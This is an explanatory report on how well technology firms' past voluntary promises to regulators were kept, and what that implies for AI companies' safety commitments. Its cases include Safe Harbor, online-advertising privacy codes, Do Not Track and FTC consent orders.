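# How well earlier technology-industry promises to regulators predicted what firms did, and what this means for AI companies' voluntary commitments

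## What does a company promise when it makes a voluntary commitment to a regulator?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government or regulator about its future conduct, without being legally required to do so. Internet, telephone and drug companies have made such promises for decades, often while legislators were considering a binding rule on the same subject.

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, codes of conduct from the G7 and Canada, and the safety commitments that companies signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul. The oldest of these is little more than three years old, so most of the evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from other industries. People already argue from that evidence,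 sometimes loosely. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) dismissed the 2023 White House promises as a "handshake agreement" that the companies would very likely break, because private firms had spent decades ignoring rules they wrote for themselves. Griffin, who runs public policy at the software maker Mozilla, did not count how many such rules firms had ignored and how many they had kept.

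### From pledge to order

Promises to regulators take several forms, and they differ mainly in what happens to a company that breaks one.

The loosest kind of voluntary commitment is a public pledge that a single firm writes and can rewrite. One example is an AI company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates AI developers' commitments poorly because the developers define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text on their own.

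An industry code is a set of promises that several firms write or adopt together, usually through a trade body. A well-known example is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association started. A trade body can put pressure on its members, and in principle expel them, but it has no power over anyone else. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an AI code can likewise bind the companies that join, but not a developer that stays out or someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

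Firms negotiate other commitments with a government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

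A condition on a merger or product approval binds a company much more tightly, because the regulator controls something the company wants. In January 2011 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, let the cable company Comcast take over the broadcaster NBCUniversal on conditions that included offering cheap broadband to low-income households. Drug regulation has a less binding version, the postmarketing commitment, in which a drug maker agrees with the US Food and Drug Administration to do a further study after the drug is approved.

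The most binding commitment is a consent order, a settlement with a regulator that carries penalties if the firm breaches it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, reached one with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The best-known consent order is Facebook's, over its privacy practices.

These last two forms are only partly voluntary. Comcast could have dropped its merger, and Rytr could have fought the complaint before a judge, but once they agreed, the terms were legally binding. Merger conditions and consent orders still belong in the comparison because they show how companies treat a promise that a court can enforce.

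### Why regulators accept promises and companies offer them

Voluntary commitments often appeal to regulators because a company can sign one much faster than a regulator can make a rule. Before the FTC can make a general rule against a deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" and then offer hearings at which interested parties can cross-examine witnesses (FTC, 2025).

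Another reason is that the firm usually knows more about its product than the agency does, and the gap widens when the product changes quickly. Defending the 2026 accord, Trump told reporters that AI models were very complex and that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". Sometimes there is also no majority for a law. Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a stopgap at a time when Congress was at an impasse, Trump opposed federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House thought that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* makes a more positive case, noting that promises let companies try out different methods, aim at something other than the lowest legal risk, and follow one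 approach across countries whose laws differ.

Companies often say openly what they want in return for a promise. A director of the American home-appliance makers' association once said that the only way for an industry to escape regulation was to "move faster than the government". In March 1995 the Wall Street Journal reported that six large securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives to head off legal restrictions. Companies also make promises to win an approval, as Comcast did, or to repair a reputation. The 2026 accord came after AI companies disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models and while towns across the United States were fighting new data centres.

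Some promises cover steps that a firm would gain from anyway, or that it already takes or has promised. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, an essay on voluntary environmental measures, Lyon mentions the theory that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, so cutting it saves money. NPR observed that the AI companies were already taking some of the steps in the 2026 accord, or had promised them before. A company will probably keep such a promise, but the promise will have changed little.

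### Promising just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the best-known economic account of why firms make these promises. The paper is about pollution, but its argument doesn't depend on that. People who want a law have to spend money and effort informing themselves, finding each other, agreeing on a demand and lobbying for it. A firm can take advantage of this by offering less than the law would require, as long as the shortfall matters less to those people than the money and effort they would save by not pursuing the law.

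Maxwell and colleagues, whose 1998 working paper sets out the model in full, divide the story into three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers look at the offer and decide whether to organise; if they do, both sides lobby, and the government settles on a mandatory cut on top of the voluntary one. Then the firms produce and sell. Consumers stay at home if

*u*(*v*) ≥ *u*(*t*) − *m* − *f*

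where *v* is the voluntary clean-up, *t* is the total clean-up they would get by fighting, *u* is what a given amount of clean-up is worth to each consumer (after any rise in prices), *m* is what each would spend on lobbying, and *f* is each one's share of the fixed cost of getting organised. Firms that want to prevent a law choose the smallest *v* that satisfies the condition.

Suppose a law would be worth $100 to each consumer, and winning it would cost each of them $30. A promise worth $70 is then enough to keep them from lobbying for the law. If winning would cost $60, a promise worth $40 is enough, and if it would cost more than $100, consumers won't lobby and firms need not promise anything. (The full model is more complicated, because the promise itself changes how hard each side lobbies.) When organising is very easy, the promise needed to placate consumers may cost firms more than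 a fight would, so they may offer nothing and risk the law being passed. The model therefore predicts voluntary promises where the threat of a law is real but the law is not certain to pass.

The wish to avoid regulation also explains why so many promises come through trade bodies. Every firm benefits when the industry avoids a law, but each would rather its rivals bore the expense. Firms that cannot coordinate forestall regulation less often, so Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition law should let companies agree on joint environmental promises.

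In the model, consumers are better off with the promise than if the industry had promised nothing and they had fought for a law. They save the cost of the campaign, and they could still have fought if the offer were too low. This result assumes that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

The paper's data fit the idea that firms restrain themselves when threatened with a law. Between 1987 and 1992, American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent, although no regulation covered those releases. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Maxwell and colleagues used this membership as a proxy for the threat of a law, but it is an imperfect one, because a firm in a state full of conservationists may also worry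 about customers, employees and lawsuits. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve releases of the same 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing or failing. Releases fell 42 per cent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 per cent for other reported chemicals, though critics accused the agency of overstating what the programme had achieved.

Maxwell and colleagues state openly that their model assumes the voluntary cut is binding, and this assumption is the weak point for anyone who wants to rely on a promise. They suggest that a firm might bind itself by building the cleaner process into its plant, selling an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it produces, or tying its public image to the promise so closely that it cannot back out. Many promises to regulators do not bind firms in any of these ways. A promise to test products, employ moderators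 or publish reports costs money every year, and a firm can stop paying.

Without that assumption, the same logic gives the firm a reason to break its promise. The firm offered just enough to keep its opponents from organising. A few years later, the bill is dead and campaigners and reporters have moved on. Breaking the promise would still save money, and the main deterrent is the chance that opponents will organise again. If that becomes less likely, the firm can comply less without provoking them. Maxwell and colleagues do not model this stage, but it follows from their finding that firms volunteer less when it is harder for consumers to fight.

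A legal threat can weaken quickly, as it did in American AI policy. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 revoked federal AI safety requirements set by the previous administration, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts as a loss of outside pressure on AI developers. On the day he signed the 2026 accord, Trump promised that his government would not limit AI development. Some threat remained, because the accord allowed for its steps to become law "over time", several state legislatures were passing AI laws, and people were suing. But a company that signed in September 2026 had little reason to expect a federal statute if it fell short.

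The argument leads to a prediction about incentives, but firms can have other reasons to keep their promises. Customers may insist on it, or staff may have built their work around the commitment. Finding out how often compliance fades requires evidence.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A legal backstop is a law or official power that can punish a firm for breaking a promise, or replace the promise with a rule. The threat of legislation is a backstop of the second kind. The main American backstop for punishing broken promises is section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress did not design it for these industries' promises about the internet or AI, which came later.

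Section 5 does not require a company to promise anything, but a promise made to the public is a statement that can be deceptive. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out the test the commission still uses. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product. The commission does not have to show that anyone was misled. It lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, and it presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. If a company told its customers that it tests every product for a certain danger before release, and it did not, the commission would have an initial basis for a deception case.

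Enforcement is slow, and Section 5 generally carries no fine for a first deception, though there are exceptions, such as when a company knowingly breaks one of the commission's formal rules. The commission first investigates, and if it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may settle by signing a consent agreement without admitting liability. The public then has thirty days to comment before the commission decides whether to make the order final. If the company later violates the final order, it owes a civil penalty for each violation, but the commission has to go to federal court to collect.

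The test leaves a lot out. It protects consumers, so it may not cover a promise to share information with a government or with rival companies, which may have too little bearing on anyone's decision to buy. The commission generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration or opinions that a company honestly holds. Vague promises are also difficult to enforce, since it would be hard to prove that a firm lacks "robust internal controls", the phrase in the 2026 accord. It is also difficult to bring a case against a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, because the company has told people what it is doing. The order of the five forms is therefore only approximate, since a precise sentence in one company's privacy policy can be easier to enforce than an accord with a president.

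The commission has no authority over banks or common carriers, the legal category that covers traditional telephone service. It also has no authority over many non-profit organisations, because the statute defines a corporation as a body that does business for its own profit or that of its members.

Enforcement also depends on whether the commission wants to act. Two commissioners dissented from the Rytr order in 2024. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, one of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. Ferguson later became chair, and in December 2025 the commission set the order aside. A change of leadership was enough to undo even a consent order, the firmest promise on the list.

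The FTC has since shown more interest in AI companies. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which developers would "likely" be advertising falsely if they steered their models' answers toward aims that users do not expect. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect interactive software as speech. A case about an explicit promise on testing or security would be more ordinary. On September 30, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing ABC News, adds that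 the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts. Officials have not said which conduct they are examining or whether it involves any voluntary commitment.

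## How can an outsider tell whether a promise was kept?

The FTC looks into a company because it suspects wrongdoing. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from its cases about particular broken promises, but little about how many promises companies kept. To find that out, someone has to decide what counts as keeping a promise and then look for evidence on the promises that nobody complained about.

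### Six ways a promise can turn out

Suppose a company promises to publish safety reports on all five of its products by 1 March.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company published all five reports by 1 March. |
| Kept late | It published all five, but not until June. |
| Kept in part | It published three and stopped. |
| Broken | It published none and never cancelled the promise. |
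| Withdrawn | In January it announced that it would not publish them. |
| Impossible to verify | It had promised only to send the reports to an agency, which will not say whether they arrived. |

The answer depends partly on when someone looks. In April, the company that published in June would have seemed to have broken its promise.

If a company announces that it is withdrawing a promise before acting against it, the promise is neither kept nor broken, because people had a chance to object. It still belongs in the total for a base rate (the share of comparable past promises that companies kept), because a regulator who relied on it has lost it just as if the company had broken it.

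Companies also drop promises without saying so. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline, which had set an emissions target for 2020. In 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. If a company never openly cancelled the old target, the fair test is to compare its actual emissions with that target, and to call the outcome unverifiable only if the emissions figures are missing.

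According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and asked whether someone reading a company's own account of each revision would learn what had changed. Companies failed to disclose 64 per cent of the significant changes if a vague mention does not count as disclosure, and 30 per cent if it does. Some of these significant changes made a commitment stronger. Both figures are rough because no second person coded the changes independently.

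### Words, purpose and effect

People who say a company kept its promise may mean that it did what it literally promised, that it achieved the promise's purpose, or that it did something it would not have done without the promise. A company can easily do one of these without the others.

One example is England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, in which the government invited companies, charities and public bodies to choose from lists of health pledges. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) examined the pledges on exercise. Of the 128 signatories to the pledge to encourage walking and cycling, 52 said they would provide changing rooms, showers or lockers. An organisation with good showers had done what the pledge asked, but the researchers found no case in which the deal seemed to be the reason for them. Signatories listed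 877 actions across all the exercise pledges studied. The researchers judged that 15 per cent were probably due to the deal and 34 per cent possibly, while 52 per cent had already happened or were already under way. They probably gave the deal too much credit, because they took the signatories' plans at face value.

The deal also served its purpose poorly. Most of the exercise pledges were to give people information or more choice, which does little by itself to make them more active. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis, describes the same pattern in the pledges on food and alcohol. It also notes that industry representatives held 16 of the 21 places on the group that shaped the deal.

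A company can meet the target it promised without achieving the promise's purpose. Harrison mentions in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that Canadian plants' reported releases of toxic chemicals fell by 30 per cent by weight between 1993 and 1998, but rose by 9 per cent when adjusted for how poisonous each chemical was. A company that had promised to cut the weight of its releases could have kept that promise while doing more harm.

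The hardest of the three questions to answer is usually whether a promise changed anything. The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, a 1991 campaign to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, met its target a year early, and by 1995 releases were 55 per cent lower than in 1988. But Harrison points out that 1988 was three years before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995, releases fell by 47 per cent, and companies that never joined accounted for about a third of that fall. Over the same period, participants cut their releases by 55 per cent and non-participants by 36 per cent. The participants' extra 19 percentage points amounted to 11 per cent of all releases in 1990.

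Even 11 per cent is probably too high. Companies that were going to make large cuts anyway had the most reason to sign up and take the credit, and an international treaty was already forcing two of the chemicals off the market. A similar Canadian programme let each plant choose its own starting year, and about half of the 67 per cent cut that participants claimed by 1998 happened before the programme existed.

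When a regulator accepts a promise in place of a law, it is most useful to compare the promise's results with what the law would have achieved. People seldom do this. Harrison observes that supporters of voluntary programmes tend to compare them with doing nothing, while critics of regulation compare it with perfect compliance.

### Where the evidence comes from

Enforcement records (complaints, settlements and judgments) are often the best evidence of what happened in a single case, because an agency with legal powers can demand internal documents. However, they leave out every promise the agency never examined.

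For promises about what happens inside a company, such as how it tests its products, the company's own report may be the only evidence, and sometimes no such report exists. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their results and 47 did not require them to monitor anything.

Companies that do report on their promises tend to publicize successes and often omit failures. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their carbon emissions by 2020. These promises were made to the public, so they are only a rough guide to promises made to regulators. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome, and all twelve announced success. Of the 78 sustainability reports found from companies that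 had missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged the failure.

Journalists covered 48 of the companies that met their targets and three of those that missed, all of which had already admitted it. Someone who relied on the news would have put the failure rate at about 6 per cent, but 12 per cent of the companies that disclosed an outcome had failed.

Hiring an outside auditor may not help much if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to plants unannounced to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant.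 The engineers found that 59 per cent were. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly, so Duflo and colleagues suspect that many auditors did not do all the tests.

The researchers then changed the rules at about half of the 473 plants in the experiment. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, rechecked a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, paid a bonus for accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from picking better people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. It also concerned legal limits rather than voluntary promises, but the same conflict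 of interest arises under the 2026 White House accord, in which AI companies agreed to hire their own auditors.

Outsiders can also test conduct directly. In a web crawl, a program visits thousands of sites and records what they do, for instance whether they keep tracking a visitor who has opted out. In a test purchase, someone poses as a customer, perhaps a teenager trying to buy something with an age limit. A registry check compares a promise with an official list, such as a register of clinical trials. Web crawls and test purchases don't rely on the company's honesty, and all three methods can be applied in the same way to many companies. But they only detect conduct that leaves a trace outside the company. A crawl can detect a tracking file but not what the company later does with the data. Tests are also more accurate if the company doesn't expect them, so it matters whether monitors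 of hate speech on internet platforms announce their checks.

The main way to find out whether a promise had any effect is to compare companies that signed it with similar companies that did not, which requires data on both groups. Harrison could do this for the 33/50 programme because American law already required plants to report their releases, whether or not they had joined.

### Why case files exaggerate failure

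Suppose companies in some industry made 200 promises and kept 140 of them, a failure rate of 30 per cent. A regulator investigates the 20 promises that look most suspicious and finds that companies broke 18. Someone who saw only those 20 cases would conclude that companies break 90 per cent of their promises. Statisticians call this error selection bias, and it arises when the cases examined are not typical of all cases.

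The regulator in this example did nothing wrong. It investigated 18 of the 60 broken promises, or 30 per cent, but only 2 of the 140 kept ones, or about 1.4 per cent. A broken promise was therefore 21 times as likely as a kept one to end up in the file, and the odds of failure in the file are too high by exactly that factor:

odds in the file = true odds × (chance of investigating a broken promise ÷ chance of investigating a kept one)

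18/2 = 60/140 × 21

An outsider who knew the factor of 21 could correct the figure, but nobody can work out that factor from the file. Even someone who knew that there were 200 promises could say only that companies had broken between 18 and 198 of them, or 9 to 99 per cent. The file also contains only 18 of the 60 broken promises. Enforcement records can therefore exaggerate the rate of failure while missing most of the failures.

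If the regulator had drawn 20 promises at random, it would have expected to find about six broken ones, and very probably between two and ten. That estimate is rough but not biased towards failure. Drawing at random requires a list of all the promises, including those that attracted no attention, so a base rate can come only from a complete list of promises of one kind or a random sample from one.

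Checking a complete list of promises sometimes overturns a reputation, because the public remembers the broken ones. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Moury, Pétry, Praprotnik and colleagues checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They found that many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, despite politicians' reputation for breaking their word.

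Complete lists of company promises are harder to find. American records of the studies drug makers have agreed to do come close. A few AI promises are also easy to count because the signatories are known. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had not published the safety framework they promised.

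### Silence and vague wording

Even with a complete list, an outsider has to decide how to score a company that doesn't report its results. Of the 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, 633 met them, 88 missed them, and 320 never disclosed what happened. The failure rate is about 8% if those 320 are counted as having met their targets and about 39% if they are counted as having missed them.

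| Treatment of the 320 silent companies | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12% (88 of 721) |
| Count them all as failures | 39% (408 of 1,041) |
| Assume that 63% of them failed | 28% (about 290 of 1,041) |

Jiang and colleagues calculated the 63 per cent from the silent companies that had promised to cut their total emissions and had published enough data to check. The other silent companies may have done better or worse, so 28 per cent is only a rough estimate, but it is probably closer to the truth than the other two figures. Some companies seem to have dropped a target they were going to miss, while others had replaced theirs with a more ambitious one.

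Leaving out silent companies means assuming that they failed as often as the rest, which is usually too generous, since a company that kept its promise has a reason to say so. Counting silence as failure is too harsh when a company never agreed to report, or when it has a good reason for secrecy, as it may when protecting an AI model from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the researchers gave companies a zero wherever they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The best approach is to give the failure rate both ways and narrow the gap by checking as many silent companies as possible.

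Some promises are so vague that more evidence would not help an outsider tell whether they were kept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve AI companies they assessed used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause keeps that promise even if it considers one only briefly and then continues development.

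Vague wording also makes scorers disagree. For the White House commitments, two researchers independently judged whether each of 16 companies had done each of 30 things. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 per cent. Since companies passed about half the items, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers named ambiguous wording as a main cause of their disagreements, which they settled by discussion.

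A scorer can leave vague promises out of the count, but that introduces selection bias. Companies may be most willing to be precise about things they already do or are sure they can do. If so, they will keep precise promises more often than vague ones, and a base rate built only from precise promises will overstate how often they keep the rest.

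## Did internet companies keep their privacy promises?

The best evidence on internet companies' privacy promises comes from two audits based on membership lists rather than complaints. Both found that many companies had failed to do simple things that any outsider could check.

### Safe Harbor

European law limits the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules. In 2000 the European Commission accepted Safe Harbor, an arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' data if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed seven privacy principles. Joining was optional, but a company that joined and then ignored the principles risked being charged with deception.

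*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), a study for the consultancy Galexia, checked all 1,597 entries on the department's list. Removing duplicates, lapsed members and a few companies that collected no European data left 1,109. Connolly then tested these companies against the basic requirements of one principle, on enforcement, which obliges a company to tell people about an independent body that will handle their complaints. Only 348 companies, or 31 per cent, passed. The most common failing was a privacy policy that named no such body.

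Some of the tests were debatable. Connolly failed 107 companies because they had chosen arbitration services that could charge as much as $1,200 an hour, and another 151 because people could see their privacy policies only by using a password or contacting the company. Even without those two tests, at most 606 companies (55 per cent) would have passed. Connolly looked only at what companies published, not at what they did with the data, and did not check the other six principles, so the share of companies that kept the whole promise was probably lower than 31 per cent.

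Another 206 organisations claimed on their websites to belong to Safe Harbor when they were not current members. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year, and Connolly found no sign that the American authorities had acted on any of them. The Department of Commerce said that Europeans regarded Safe Harbor as a "gold standard".

European reviews in 2002 and 2004 had already found similar problems, so officials had several years' warning. When Galexia looked again in 2013, it reported some improvement in compliance and enforcement, but still a high level of false claims. The European Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance.

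### The advertisers' code

Online advertisers track what people look at across websites and use it to choose which ads to show them. They mostly do this with cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. In 1999 a group of these companies formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and offered the FTC a set of privacy principles. The commission called the principles "solid" in 2000. But because a code could not bind companies that refused to join or later left, it still asked Congress for a law, which Congress never passed.

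When the FTC took up the subject again in 2009, a wider group of trade bodies wrote a new code and ran it through the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). One of these bodies, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "Fend off adverse legislation and regulation" among its core objectives. The code required companies to put a notice on pages where they collected or used data for targeted ads, and to let people opt out.

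Komanduri, Shay and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested both requirements in *AdChoices?* (2011). They visited four pages on each of the 100 most popular American websites and looked for pages that showed ads unrelated to their content and where an NAI member was tracking visitors. In spring 2011 they found 164 such pages, and 35 per cent carried the notice. In late summer they found 155, and 50 per cent carried it.

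The code required a notice only for targeted ads, and the researchers could not tell which ads were targeted. Industry estimates suggested that about 80 per cent were, so untargeted ads can explain only part of the gap. There was also some disagreement about what the rule meant. Stanford CIS (2011), a Stanford law school centre, thought that a link to the DAA in a website's privacy policy could satisfy the formal requirement. If Stanford was right, more companies were following the letter of the code, but the code required very little of them.

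Companies did better on the contents of their own privacy policies. In February 2011, 55 of the NAI's 66 members met every notice rule the researchers checked except the requirement to state that they adhered to the DAA's code. Only two members stated this. By the end of August, the NAI had 74 members, and 18 stated it.

Every member offered a way to opt out, but it did not always work. In August the NAI's opt-out page worked for all members in two browsers and failed for ten of them in Internet Explorer. Four companies disclosed in their privacy policies that some earlier opt-outs might have stopped working or had never registered properly.

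Opting out also meant less than many people probably assumed. Of the 69 members that defined opting out in August, 27 promised only to stop showing targeted ads, and three of those said they would keep collecting data.

The companies improved most when they faced a deadline. The Interactive Advertising Bureau had told its members to comply by 29 August 2011 and added enforcement provisions to its version of the code. Komanduri and colleagues saw 22 NAI members change their privacy policies that month, ten in the last week. By then the companies had known the rules for two years. The NAI's own report on 2010 concluded that the "vast majority" of the 34 members it evaluated were meeting their obligations, although it too recorded opt-outs that failed.

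Even where the notice appeared, few people understood it. In a 2012 Carnegie Mellon experiment, *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, 45 per cent of the participants who saw the label "AdChoices" thought it was there to sell advertising space, and only 27 per cent realised that it offered a way to stop tailored ads. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, a later study of sales on an ad exchange, found that 0.23 per cent of the ads shown to Americans went to people who had opted out. Confusion over the notice is probably part of the reason the share was so low, since surveys had found strong concern about privacy, though some people may have been content with targeted ads. An advertiser could therefore comply fully with the code even though most people didn't know they could opt out.

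### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users signal to every website that they did not want to be tracked. The signal did not block anything, so it worked only if the companies that received it honored it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, was trying to define what those companies should do.

On 23 February 2012 the White House announced that internet companies and advertising networks were "committing to use Do Not Track technology", and W3C (2012) welcomed the announcement the same day. The companies delivered nearly 90 per cent of targeted online ads and were supposed to have the system working within nine months.

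The advertisers' own wording was narrower than the White House's. *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards* (Mastria, 2013) reproduced for a Senate committee the text that the DAA had read out at the White House. Companies would have to honour the signal only if a user had been told what it did, including that "some data may still be collected", and had then actively chosen it. They could also still collect data for some purposes, including market research and product development. Someone who had heard only the White House's version could reasonably have expected the tracking to stop.

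The arrangement broke down within months. Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The DAA then told its members they did not have to honour signals "fixed by the browser manufacturers", AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?* reported. Mastria, who ran the DAA, told the senators that Microsoft had gone back on an agreement it had supported, because a default was not a user's choice. Mastria also criticised Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, for offering a box to tick without explaining that some data collection would continue. Mastria blamed the W3C too, for failing to reach agreement in nearly two years. The DAA said that people could meanwhile use its own opt-out page, and that more than a million had done so in 2012.

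The complaint about Microsoft was a fair reading of the promise, which excluded signals that the user had not chosen. But it did not justify ignoring Firefox users, who had turned the signal on themselves. The DAA's reason for ignoring them was that they had not been given the required explanation. The text did not specify who had to provide it, though, and the advertisers could have offered to. Because the promise depended on software that the advertisers did not control, they could decline to carry it out and still maintain that they had never broken it.

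The Digital Advertising Alliance left the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) working group on Do Not Track in September 2013, and Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in 2015. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard.

### Orders against Google, Twitter and Facebook

Google, Twitter and Facebook each settled an FTC privacy complaint in the early 2010s by accepting a twenty-year consent order. Each later paid a penalty after the commission accused it of violating its order. These cases show how long enforcement takes and what it costs a company but, like other case files, they cannot give a rate of compliance.

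The FTC's order against Google resulted from Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail in 2010. Google had told Gmail users that it would ask before using their information for anything other than email, and the FTC said Google had used that information to set up Buzz without asking. The order, which became final in October 2011, barred Google from misrepresenting how it handled people's data.

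By February 2012 a Stanford researcher had found that Google was placing advertising cookies in Safari, Apple's browser, after telling users that Safari's default settings would keep these cookies out. The FTC accused Google of breaking the order by misleading these users, and of falsely claiming to follow the NAI's code. Google paid $22.5 million, about 0.06 per cent of its 2011 revenue, in August 2012, ten months after the order took effect. It denied breaking the order. It said that its instructions to Safari users dated from 2009, before Apple changed how the browser treated cookies, and that the cookies had collected no personal information.

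Twitter's case took much longer. The company had assured users that it protected their private information, but in 2009 hackers gained administrative control of the service. An order that became final in March 2011 barred Twitter from misleading people about the privacy or security of their data. From 2013 to 2019 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, then let advertisers use this information to target ads. More than 140 million people provided it. Twitter disclosed the practice itself in October 2019 and called it an error. It paid a $150 million penalty in May 2022, eleven years after the order and nine years after the conduct began. The penalty was about 3 per cent of its 2021 revenue.

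In 2011, the FTC complained that apps could access information that Facebook users had restricted to friends, if those friends used the apps. Its order, made final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting users' control over their data and required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. According to the FTC, Facebook removed a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy settings page four months later, while the sharing continued. A researcher used one such app to gather data on up to 87 million people, which ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

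The required assessments did not stop this. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to carry them out, and in 2017 the firm concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Journalists exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair the following year. Like the Indian pollution auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers was paid by the company it examined, but this single case cannot show that payment caused the failure.

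In July 2019, nearly seven years after the order became final, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, without admitting the allegations. The settlement also imposed a stricter order, which a court approved in 2020. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply again and proposed to stop it from profiting from the data of users under 18. The allegations included failures in the required privacy programme and, as the campaign group EPIC noted in support of the commission, problems with children's safety on the Messenger Kids app between 2017 and 2019. All three commissioners then in office voted to start the proceeding, but according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, one of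 them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the restriction on minors' data was closely enough related to the alleged violations.

Meta's lawyer told the FTC at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputed the alleged facts, and that the commission had no power to rewrite the order even if they were true (FTC, 2024). The commission rejected the argument about its powers in January 2025 (Law360, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*). A federal judge had already refused to halt the proceeding, finding that Meta was unlikely to succeed on any of its claims (The Record).

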